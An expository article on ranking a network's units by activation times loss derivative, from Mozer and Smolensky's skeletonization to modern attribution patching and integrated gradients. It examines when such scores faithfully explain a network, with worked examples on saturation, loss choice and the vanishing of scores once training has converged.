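# Selecting neurons during training by the derivative of the loss, and whether the selection explains the network

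## What the method does, and what would make its result a faithful explanation

Selecting neurons by the derivative of the loss ranks the parts of a neural network by how much the network depends on them. For each part, the training procedure estimates how much worse the network would perform without it, then keeps, deletes or further trains the part accordingly. Engineers use such rankings for pruning, which makes a trained network smaller so that it needs less computation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use nearly the same rankings to find the parts behind a particular behaviour. The idea dates from 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* proposed it for both purposes. It is harder to tell whether the selected parts explain the network than whether they allow a smaller one, and the answer depends on what an explanation is required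 to do.

### Units, loss and removal

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation, written h, which varies with the input. The same reasoning applies to a channel in an image network (the grid of activations that one filter produces), so "unit" covers channels as well.

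The loss, L, is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones over a set of examples. Training lowers it in many small steps. At each step, an algorithm called back-propagation works backwards from the loss through the layers and calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. On the way, it also calculates ∂L/∂h for every unit, which is how the loss would change if that unit's activation, h, rose slightly. Ordinary training uses the values for units only to calculate those for weights, but the ranking method also uses them to rank the units.

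Removing a unit means holding its activation at zero on every input, so that nothing it computes reaches later layers. An experimenter can instead use the unit's average activation, or its activation on some other input. The number substituted for the activation is called the baseline value, and it can determine the result.

### From removal to a slope

A tempting shortcut is to judge a unit by the size of its outgoing weights. Mozer and Smolensky rejected it. The effects of several large weights can cancel. The receiving units may be saturated, meaning that they already sit so near the end of their range that more input hardly moves them. Or the unit may have almost the same activation on every input, in which case a constant could do its job. What one wants to know, they argued, is how well the network does with the unit and without it:

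removal effect = L(without the unit) − L(with the unit)

A positive removal effect means that the network does worse without the unit. Measuring it is simple but slow. One switches off a unit, runs the whole training set through the network, records the loss, then restores the unit and repeats the process for the next. With n units and p training examples, that takes on the order of n × p presentations. Mozer and Smolensky's networks had only a handful of units, but larger networks need far more presentations. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) tested pruning on VGG-16, an image network with 4,224 convolutional channels, so one round of scoring would take 4,224 passes through the data. The language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each.

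To avoid the cost, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate on each unit, a multiplier α between the unit and everything that it feeds. Later layers receive αh instead of h. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. The removal effect is then

L(α = 0) − L(α = 1).

Back-propagation can supply the slope ∂L/∂α at α = 1, which measures how fast the loss changes as the gate just begins to close. Suppose that the loss followed a straight line all the way from α = 1 to α = 0. Closing the gate moves α by −1, so the loss would change by exactly minus the slope. The method assumes that this holds approximately:

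L(α = 0) − L(α = 1) ≈ −∂L/∂α, taken at α = 1.

One more step removes the gate from the formula. The gate affects the loss only through the product αh. A small change dα alters that product by h·dα, and so alters the loss by h·dα times the derivative of the loss with respect to the product. At α = 1 the product is simply h. Therefore

derivative score = −∂L/∂α = −h·∂L/∂h.

Computing the score doesn't require changing any gate, and Mozer and Smolensky call the α's a notational convenience. For each unit and example, the score uses the activation from the forward pass and the derivative from the backward pass. A single pair of passes gives these values for all units. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put the same gate on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between word positions, and pointed out that scoring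 them is no slower than training.

Throughout, a positive score means that the network would probably do worse without the unit, and a negative score means that it would probably do better. For example, if a unit has activation 2 on some input and ∂L/∂h = −0.3, a slightly higher activation would lower the loss. The score is −(2 × −0.3) = +0.6, the estimated increase in loss if the unit is removed. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time. Eight of the removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. Many later authors, including Michel and colleagues and Molchanov and colleagues, take the absolute value of the product, which discards the distinction between helpful and harmful units.

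The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the activation h goes to zero. Molchanov and colleagues reach the same product by expanding the loss as a Taylor series in h and keeping the first-order term. Their derivation shows that this omits h²/2 times the second derivative of the loss, taken somewhere between 0 and h. The estimate is therefore worst where activations are large and the loss curves sharply between 0 and h. They left the term out largely because it takes too much computation, which is a reasonable engineering decision but doesn't show that the term is small.

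### The loop, and what it was for

Mozer and Smolensky trained the network until its outputs fell within a set margin of the targets, computed the score for every unit, removed the unit with the lowest score, and repeated the process. They fixed the number of removals in advance, and suggested that a jump in the lowest remaining score might signal that removing more units would damage the network. Recomputing the scores each round matters because removing a component changes activations and derivatives throughout the network, which makes the old scores outdated. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) makes this point about attention heads.

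The practical one of their two aims was to improve learning. A network with many hidden units (those between input and output) learns its training examples quickly, but it has many ways to fit them and may settle on one that works badly on new cases. A small network learns slowly but tends to generalise better. Starting with a large network and trimming it might combine fast learning with better generalisation. On their toy problems, trimmed networks reached a solution more often than networks that were small from the start.

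The other aim was understanding. A person can read a very small network as a few rules, and Mozer and Smolensky said they might prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is right in all of them. That preference is reasonable, but because the loop retrains after each removal, the final rules describe the skeleton, which is a different network from the original. The skeleton is enough for someone who wants a simple network, but using it to explain how the original worked still requires an argument that the two work alike.

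Most later interpretability work therefore leaves the weights unchanged and removes parts of the network only as an experiment. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) took the head-pruning score of Michel and colleagues, extended it to any component with a differentiable output, and replaced the loss with a measure of the behaviour under study. The calculation is nearly the same, but people now draw much stronger conclusions from it.

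### Faithful, sufficient, specific, necessary

A good explanation of a network is usually called "faithful", but the term has no settled definition. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the more plausible explanations mark the correct answers, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the network will fail on some input.

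We can call an explanation faithful to the extent that it correctly predicts what interventions on the network do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a similar standard, equating faithfulness with accuracy and "Novel Success under interventions". A derivative score alone predicts very little about an intervention's effects, because it gives one number for the change in total loss and doesn't indicate which inputs will go wrong or how.

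A claim that neurons matter needs to name the intervention used to test them, because different interventions can give opposite answers about the same units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities, partly by activation times derivative and partly by actual removal. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, because the neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. Mozer and Smolensky warned about such constant units in 1988, but their gate does not detect them, because setting α = 0 removes the constant too. The experiments showed that these neurons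 matter when set to zero, but did not support the claim that they carry the answer.

Three properties of a selected set need separate tests. A set is sufficient for an effect if the set produces it. Experimenters test this in two ways, which are not equivalent. They either keep the set running and replace everything else, or change only the set's activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use the second test on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet…", where the model must prefer "is" to "are". They copy the set's activations from the plural sentence ("The keys…") into the singular one and measure how far the preference moves towards the one the full plural sentence produces. For 18 neurons and one attention head in the language model pythia-1b, it moved 83% of the way.

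A set is specific if comparable random sets do not produce the effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits (small subnetworks that supposedly carry out a task) with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100. Li and Subramani use "specific" to mean that a circuit matters more to its own task than to other tasks, which is better called task-specificity. A circuit can be specific without being very task-specific. Their circuits of attention heads and larger blocks generally did more damage than random sets when removed, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's, depending on the scoring method.

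A set is necessary if the effect cannot occur without it. In practice, researchers measure necessity by degree, as the share of the effect that disappears when they remove the set. When Yao and colleagues replaced the activations of the same 18 neurons and one head with their averages, the model lost 78% of its preference for the right verb, so the set is important but other parts of the model also contribute. A group can also be necessary without each of its members being necessary. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a six-neuron group that passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency, although a few of the other members can compensate for the loss of its strongest neuron.

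According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers often call a circuit faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient. This shorthand omits which intervention they used and how the circuit compares with random sets.

### Three claims that often run together

A paper that ranks units by derivative and presents the top-ranked units as an explanation may be making any of three claims. The approximation claim is that each unit's score is close to the effect of removing that unit. The sufficiency claim is that the selected units are enough to produce the behaviour. The mechanism claim is that the selected units are the ones the network uses to produce the behaviour when nobody interferes with it.

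Accurate scores do not guarantee a sufficient set, because they measure the effect of removing one unit while all the others remain. If two units do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both score near zero. Selecting the highest scorers then leaves both out, and the selected units may fail to produce the behaviour. This kind of redundancy is common. Michel and colleagues could remove most heads in their translation model individually with little effect, but quality dropped sharply once they pruned more than about a fifth of the heads together.

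A sufficient set of neurons also need not be the mechanism. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz then overwrote 12 selected neurons with their activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This flipped the preferred answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did, so the selected group was sufficient and specific. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the preference alone. Either subset, reported by itself, would have looked like the only set of neurons responsible for the answer. These subset tests measured the model's relative preference for the two answers and did not check the text it would generate.

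Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the test in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs that the circuit receives, so a circuit can score well because it still works with the replacements. They compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of cases, the circuit with the higher standard score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. This second measure also compares outputs under replacement, so the result shows that two behavioural measures disagree, but does not observe a mechanism directly. A circuit that scored higher on both could still compute its answers in a way the intact network does not. Yao and colleagues claim about as much as the evidence supports. They treat derivative-based scores as a "hypothesis generator" and then test the candidates by intervention.

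### Scores taken during training

Training keeps changing the weights, and a score is a derivative at the current weights, so it describes the network only at that moment. Scores from very early in training may contain little information. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at successive stages of training a small translation model. During the first two passes through the data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original quality.

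The ranking can keep changing after the network's behaviour has stabilised. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b chose the right verb in 99% of the sentence pairs of Yao and colleagues, and it was still at 95% at the end. Early on, two attention heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and one of the original two eventually contributed almost nothing. The neurons at the subject word changed less. At step 18,000, 21 of them accounted for at least half of the effect, by both necessity and sufficiency, and 18 of those were still in the corresponding set at the end of training.

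## Choosing what to differentiate

A derivative score estimates how much a chosen quantity would change if the unit were removed. The training loss is a convenient choice because back-propagation already computes its derivatives. But training drives those derivatives towards zero, so scores based on the loss become less reliable as the network improves. Mozer and Smolensky had this problem with a network of only two hidden units.

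### The rule and the exception

Mozer and Smolensky's network has four binary inputs, A to D, and one output. The output should be on whenever A and B are both on (the rule), and also when all four inputs are off (the exception). After training, one of the two hidden units responds to the rule and the other to the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 input patterns and the exception unit for one. Deleting the exception unit would leave a network that follows one short rule and gets 15 patterns right, so a pruning procedure ought to remove that unit first.

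Mozer and Smolensky trained the network 100 times and scored both units with two error functions. With the linear error, which adds up |target − output|, the rule unit averaged 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. The standard errors were 0.003 and 0.005, so chance does not explain the gap. Training minimised the quadratic error, which adds up (target − output)². With this error, the rule unit averaged 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, so pruning by these scores would have deleted the rule unit and kept the exception unit.

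The order reversed because the derivative of a squared error is proportional to the remaining error. The exception is always the last pattern the network learns, so it has the largest error when training stops. Suppose the output is 0.02 away from its target on each of the 15 other patterns and 0.3 away on the exception. The squared error's derivative is then 0.04 on each ordinary pattern and 0.6 on the exception, so the exception has as much weight as the other 15 patterns together. The linear error has a derivative of 1 or −1 on every pattern, however small the error is.

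Mozer and Smolensky therefore kept training with the quadratic error and computed the scores in a separate backward pass with the linear error. The linear scores would also shrink if training pushed the outputs far enough towards the limits of the output unit's squashing function, because the function flattens there and its slope is a factor in the derivative.

### Why the score vanishes at the end of training

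The difficulty also arises in larger networks and with losses other than squared error. A short mathematical derivation shows what happens to the score once training has finished.

Take a unit with activation h and outgoing weights w₁, w₂ and so on. With a gate on the unit, the j-th receiving unit gets wⱼ·α·h. The gate and the weight appear only as a product, so closing the gate by 1% has exactly the same effect as shrinking every outgoing weight by 1%. At α = 1, this gives

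∂L/∂α = Σⱼ wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ.

*FreezeNet* (2020) differentiates the loss with respect to a mask on each individual weight. This derivative equals the weight times the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight.

At a stationary point of the total training loss, every ∂L/∂wⱼ is zero, so the derivative score summed over the training set is zero for every unit, whether or not the network depends on it. The effect of removing a unit can still be large. For example, if the loss follows c(1 − α)² as the gate α closes from 1 to 0, its slope at α = 1 is zero, but removing the unit raises the loss by c.

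Many training procedures also use weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)·Σw² to the loss and so pulls every weight towards zero. Training then comes to rest where the two pulls balance, at ∂L/∂wⱼ = −λwⱼ. Substituting this into the sum gives

derivative score = −∂L/∂α = λ · Σⱼ wⱼ².

The score no longer vanishes, but it now ranks units by the size of their outgoing weights, which can be measured without data or derivatives. Size is somewhat informative, because weight decay shrinks any weight unless the gradient of the loss counteracts it. But size measures the weights rather than what the unit does, and Mozer and Smolensky designed their score to replace weight size as a criterion. Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, also warn that pruning by size often removes the wrong weights, because a small weight can be necessary for low error.

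*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) gives a result for single weights that shows what the score measures before training ends. When training follows the slope of the loss in very small steps, without weight decay, half the square of a weight grows at a rate equal to the negative of the weight times its derivative. The derivative score is the sum of these rates over a unit's outgoing weights. A high score halfway through training therefore means that training is currently strengthening the unit's outgoing connections. A score near zero may mean that the unit is useless or that training has finished adjusting it.

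The derivation assumes that the score uses the same loss and examples as training, and that it sums positive and negative values with their signs kept. It also assumes that the unit affects the loss only through its outgoing weights, which must all be trainable and not shared with other units. The second result also requires the decay to be the plain squared penalty. Large networks often stop training well short of a stationary point, and then the scores need not be zero or follow weight size exactly. Scores on new examples, or on a narrow subset of the training examples, need not be zero either.

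Even at a stationary point, the derivatives on individual examples can be large and cancel in the total, which is one reason to take absolute values example by example. Taking absolute values doesn't help if the network fits every example perfectly under a squared error, since each example's derivative is then zero. Pruning before training avoids the problem, because an untrained network is usually far from a stationary point. Tanaka and colleagues compare two methods that prune before training.

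### Optimal Brain Damage: using the curvature instead

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, started from the same fact about finished training and responded differently. They wanted to delete single weights. Because they assumed that training had converged, they dropped the first-order term of the Taylor series and used the next one, which depends on curvature (how quickly the slope itself changes). If H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight w, the estimated cost of setting the weight to zero is

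½ · H · w².

The curvature survives where the slope doesn't. For a squared error, the second derivative with respect to the output unit's total input a is

2f′(a)² − 2(target − output)·f″(a),

where f is the squashing function. When the network gets an example exactly right, the second term disappears. The first remains, and it depends on how strongly the output responds to its input. A weight can therefore have a high score on an example that the network has learned perfectly, unless the output has reached the flat part of f.

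To make the calculation feasible, Le Cun and colleagues also assumed that the loss is nearly quadratic and that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects. The second assumption avoids computing a second derivative for every pair of weights, which would mean about 6.5 million of them for their digit-reading network of about 2,600 trainable parameters. The second derivatives they kept, one per parameter, take about as much computation as first derivatives. On that network, the predicted rise in loss agreed well with the actual rise for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the two diverged, partly because the neglected interactions between weights had become more important.

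Those interactions matter even more for whole units. Closing a unit's gate shrinks all its outgoing weights together, so the curvature along the gate includes a term for every pair of them. Two large weights may have opposite effects that cancel. Deleting either one alone then appears to raise the loss a lot, although deleting both would change nothing. Hassibi and Stork criticised *Optimal Brain Damage* for leaving out the interactions. They compared their own method with *Optimal Brain Damage* and pruning by size on a small network trained on exclusive-or (output on when exactly one of two inputs is on), and only theirs deleted the correct weights every time.

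A better estimate of the loss may not help if the loss measures the wrong thing. Le Cun and colleagues also used their scores to look for expendable parts of an earlier digit network, and found that they could cut out its second-to-last layer. Removing it raised the squared error tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new examples, but the network misclassified slightly fewer of the new digits. They took this as a sign that squared error was not the best objective for the task.

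### Loss, one answer, or two answers compared

Modern classifiers and language models produce one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The training loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest.

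An invented example shows how much the choice of quantity matters. After "The key to the cabinet", a model gives the correct next word, "is", a probability of 0.90, "are" 0.06 and "was" 0.04. Four units each change the logits directly. The first three columns of scores estimate the harm of removing the unit, as a rise in cross-entropy or a fall in the logit quantity. The last column estimates how far "is" minus "are" would fall if the unit's activation were replaced with its activation on the plural version, "The keys to the cabinet".

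| What the unit does | Cross-entropy | Logit of "is" | "is" minus "are" | Contrast with the plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all three logits by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises "is" by 1, equally active in both sentences | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowers "are" by 1, inactive in the plural sentence | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers "was" by 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Differentiating cross-entropy shows which units reduce error. It counts every unit that moves probability towards the correct answer, including one that only suppresses an unlikely alternative. But the scores shrink as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, the same weakness that distorted the rule-plus-exception scores. If the model gave "is" a probability of 0.99 and the other two probabilities shrank in proportion, every score in the cross-entropy column would be ten times smaller, while the other columns would stay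 the same.

In *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (2022), Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues argue that a neuron adding 0.2% to the correct answer matters less when the model is already 95% confident than when it is 50% confident. So they ranked the neurons of an image classifier for Mars rover pictures by their contribution to cross-entropy. They also measured each neuron's contribution to the probability of each class. One highly ranked neuron raised the probability of "distant landscape" when that was correct, but slightly lowered the probability of the right answer on pictures of the sun. The overall ranking hid this difference because it combined both effects into one number.

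An engineer who wants the smallest accurate classifier needs the ranking by loss, but the scores for a single class are more useful for learning how the network recognises that class. When Lundstrom and colleagues switched off the 400 of 3,894 active neurons that contributed most to "drill hole", accuracy on drill-hole pictures fell to zero and accuracy on the other four classes did not change.

Differentiating a single logit shows what raises the score of one particular answer. The derivative doesn't shrink merely because the softmax has become confident. For networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise) and no constant terms, a theorem of Tanaka and colleagues implies that the products h·∂z/∂h, where h is a unit's output, add up over a layer to the logit z, so these scores divide the logit among the layer's units.

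However, a logit has no fixed meaning on its own, because adding the same amount to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. That amount can depend on the input in any way. The first unit in the table only adds the same amount to every logit, yet it receives the maximum score for raising "is". *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that such additions can change a logit's derivatives arbitrarily without changing the classifier's predictions.

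Adding the same input-dependent amount to every logit can change the logits' derivatives without changing the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. After the change, a heatmap based on logits marked the upper left corner of the picture instead of a football, while the heatmap based on probabilities stayed the same. That change was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that separate training runs may produce networks that behave alike but have very different logits. Derivatives of the probabilities avoid this problem, but they shrink as the model becomes certain.

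*Conversations* (2025) defines the logit difference as the logit of the desired word minus that of a prominent undesired one. The subtraction cancels anything added to both logits, and the result still doesn't flatten when the model is confident. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the logit difference is a standard measure in activation patching, where researchers copy activations from one input into the network's run on another. It captures only what favours one of the two words over the other, so the unit that suppresses "was" scores zero in the table.

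The logit difference also has no upper limit. Raising it from 5 to 10 increases the probability of the preferred answer of the two only from 99.3% to 99.995%. A unit responsible for that increase gets a large score, although the model would almost always have picked the same answer without it. For the same reason, a selected part of a network can have a larger logit difference than the whole network, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out.

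### When the target is the model's own output

Choosing two answers in advance is awkward when nobody knows which alternatives matter. Researchers can instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities over all possible answers are from the original ones. But this measure has the vanishing-score problem, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The divergence is zero for the unaltered model and can never be negative, so the unaltered model is at the minimum. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the altered probability minus the original one, which is zero at that point. The scores are therefore zero on every example, even without positive and negative values cancelling.

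The first-order estimate is therefore zero whatever the true effect, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also notes. Its experiments measured the divergence directly, by removing components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes an alternative: averaging derivatives along a path away from the unaltered model, since the slope along that path is no longer zero.

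KL divergence can be a reasonable measure for experimenters who have enough compute to intervene directly. Syed and colleagues tested how well automatic methods recovered circuits that people had already worked out for three language tasks. Derivative scores based on task-specific measures such as the logit difference did better on two tasks, and exact intervention with KL divergence did better on the third. They caution that the human-made circuits are imperfect.

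### Comparing two kinds of input

A logit difference compares two answers to the same input. To find out which units carry the information that separates two behaviours, researchers also compare inputs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each neuron by the difference between its activations on an original and an alternative input, multiplied by the derivative of the task measure. If M is that measure, the estimated fall in M when the neuron takes on its alternative activation is

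(h on the original − h on the alternative) · ∂M/∂h.

A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between "key" and "keys" and the output is sensitive to that activation. The twelve neurons from Yavuz's capital-city questions would score close to zero here, because their activations barely varied.

Choosing the answers takes as much care as choosing the inputs. Yao and colleagues count a model as correct on a sentence pair only if it prefers "is" after the singular subject and "are" after the plural one. A model that always preferred "is" would get every singular sentence right without using the subject's number. Scoring units raises the same problem. Averaging a unit's contribution to "is" minus "are" over singular and plural sentences finds units that always favour "is", but the contributions of a unit that switches with the subject cancel out. Measuring the correct verb minus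 the incorrect one in each sentence instead finds the units that switch and cancels out those that always favour "is".

Contrast scores can mislead anyone who wants to prune the model. A neuron that helps the model produce any verb at all may be equally active after "key" and "keys". Its contrast score is then zero, even though removing the neuron might stop the model from producing either "is" or "are".

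## Computing a unit's score from the derivative

Back-propagation gives the derivative ∂L/∂h for every unit. Turning it into an estimate of the removal effect takes at least one more step, and researchers have proposed several, which can give very different scores to the same unit. A loss that depends on only two units is enough to compare them:

L = max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂)

Both units lower the loss until their activations add up to 1. Beyond that point the loss is zero and more activation has no effect, a simple case of saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-input function of the same kind to show how derivatives can fail.

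In the unsaturated state, h = (0.5, 0.2), the loss is 0.3. Removing unit 1 raises it to 0.8 and removing unit 2 raises it to 0.5, so the removal effects are 0.5 and 0.2. In the saturated state, h = (1, 0.2), the loss is 0. Removing unit 1 raises it to 0.8, but removing unit 2 doesn't change it, because unit 1 alone keeps the loss at 0.

The formulas below are for a loss. For a measure where higher is better, such as a logit difference, they apply without the minus sign.

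### The derivative alone

The simplest score is −∂L/∂h. *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lo, Cohen and Ding) uses the derivative alone on a small face-recognition network, but differentiates the network's output for the correct person instead of the loss.

In the unsaturated state, the bare derivative gives both units a score of 1, although removing unit 1 does two and a half times as much damage as removing unit 2. The derivative measures the effect of slightly increasing a unit's activation, without accounting for how large that activation already is. If unit 2's activation were 0, its score would still be 1, even though removing it would change nothing.

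The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The unit's activation becomes ten times larger, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation becomes ten times smaller. A ranking by bare derivatives would therefore place the unit lower, although it contributes the same amount to the network's output.

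A channel has one activation for each position in the image, so Lo and colleagues had to combine many derivatives into one score. They took the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, which discards the signs. A channel that helps in one part of the image and does equal harm in another therefore gets a high score, even if the two effects would cancel when the channel is removed.

### Multiplying by the activation or by a distance

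Multiplying by the activation gives Mozer and Smolensky's derivative score, −h·∂L/∂h. In the unsaturated state, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2, exactly the effects of removing the units. Rescaling a unit's weights no longer changes its score, because the factor of 10 in the activation cancels the factor of one tenth in the derivative.

A single gate on a channel would multiply its activations at all positions, so the estimated effect of closing the gate is the sum of the products over positions. Molchanov and colleagues instead average the products and take the absolute value. They also divide each layer's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, because the scale of the raw scores varies with depth. After this division, the sum and the average give the same result, but the scores are no longer estimates in units of loss, and they don't show whether one layer matters more than another.

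The product still uses only the slope at the current activation. In the saturated state, the slope is zero, so both units score 0. That score is correct for unit 2, but removing unit 1 would increase the loss by 0.8.

The product can also be far too large. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, consider an output equal to max(h − 1, 0). If h is 1.01, the output is 0.01 and its slope is 1, so derivative times activation gives 1.01. Removing the unit would change the output by only 0.01. (They place the activation just below 1, but the slope there is zero. The argument works just above 1.)

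A more general formula replaces the activation with its distance from a baseline value b:

score = −(h − b)·∂L/∂h

With b = 0, this formula gives the derivative score. The contrast between "key" and "keys" in the previous section used the same formula, with b taken from the other sentence.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses temperature scales to explain why multiplying the derivative by the distance from a baseline gives the same score when the units change. Suppose that a model takes a temperature of 10 °C as input and the baseline is 0 °C. If the model is adapted to Fahrenheit, these values become 50 and 32. The derivative per degree shrinks to 5/9 of its old value, while the distance grows from 10 to 18, so their product stays the same. The derivative times the temperature itself changes from 10 to about 28 times the old derivative. Multiplying by the activation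 therefore makes sense only when zero is a meaningful point of comparison. Zero is meaningful for a unit that an engineer is about to delete, but not always for one that an interpretability researcher is studying.

The distance formula takes little enough computation for very detailed searches. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses it to approximate activation patching between a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs in a key detail. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the derivatives. Since a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, regardless of how many units are scored. Testing every attention head of GPT-2 XL separately at every position of a 100-word-piece prompt would take about 30,000 times as much computation. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair,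 because a sensible experimenter would first patch whole heads and then split up only the important ones.

### Averaging the derivative along a path

All these formulas take the derivative at a single point. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) averages it over a collection of inputs that the investigator chooses, and calls the result internal influence. If the collection is a single input, internal influence is the derivative at that input. The collection can also be all pictures of cats, to find the units that influence that class in general, or all the points on a straight line between an input and a baseline input. For a picture and a black baseline, that line consists of the same picture at every brightness from black to full.

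A line of this kind can help with saturation. Suppose that both activations in the example grow in proportion as the picture brightens, so that at a fraction t of the way along the line they equal (t, 0.2t). The loss falls until 1.2t = 1, at t = 0.833, and is flat after that. The derivative is therefore −1 for the first 83.3% of the line, and both units have an influence of 0.833 after the change of sign.

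The scores are no longer zero, but they are the same for both units because internal influence leaves out the activation. Internal influence can also have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a unit whose activation goes from 0 at the baseline to −1 at the input. The next layer copies this activation to the output, so the unit lowers the output by 1, but its internal influence is +1. They also found sign errors in a real sentiment classifier.

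Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, multiplies the average derivative by the distance travelled. They developed it for pixels and words, but the formula works equally well on a layer of activations:

score = −(h − b) · (average of ∂L/∂h on the straight line from the baseline to the actual activations)

Starting from zero, this gives 1 × 0.833 = 0.833 for unit 1 and 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.167 for unit 2. The scores add up to 1, which is how much the loss rises when both units are removed. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. The scores for any complete layer add up to the same total, so adding scores from two layers would count the same change twice.

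Neither score equals the unit's removal effect, which is 0.8 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. Each removal effect compares the network with and without one unit while the other stays in place. Integrated gradients instead divides the total effect of removing both units between them. Other divisions are also reasonable, such as the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each unit's effect over the two orders of removal. Removing unit 1 first has an effect of 0.8, and then removing unit 2 adds 0.2. In the opposite order, removing unit 2 has no effect, and then removing unit 1 has an effect of 1. The averages are 0.9 for unit 1 and 0.1 for unit 2.

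Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two ways of dividing credit on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each number half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable variables, though averages over several paths can also do this. Their practical objection to the Shapley value is the amount of computation it takes. A picture of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders of its pixels, and sampling even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

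### Conductance and neuron integrated gradients

Hidden activations depend on the input, so one can also follow them as the input changes from its baseline to its actual value. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the resulting score conductance:

conductance = −Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂h)·(∂h/∂xᵢ) dt

Here xᵢ is one number in the input, xᵢ′ is its baseline value, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The product inside the integral is the effect of a change in xᵢ on the unit, multiplied by the effect of a change in the unit on the loss. The sum adds these effects over the whole input.

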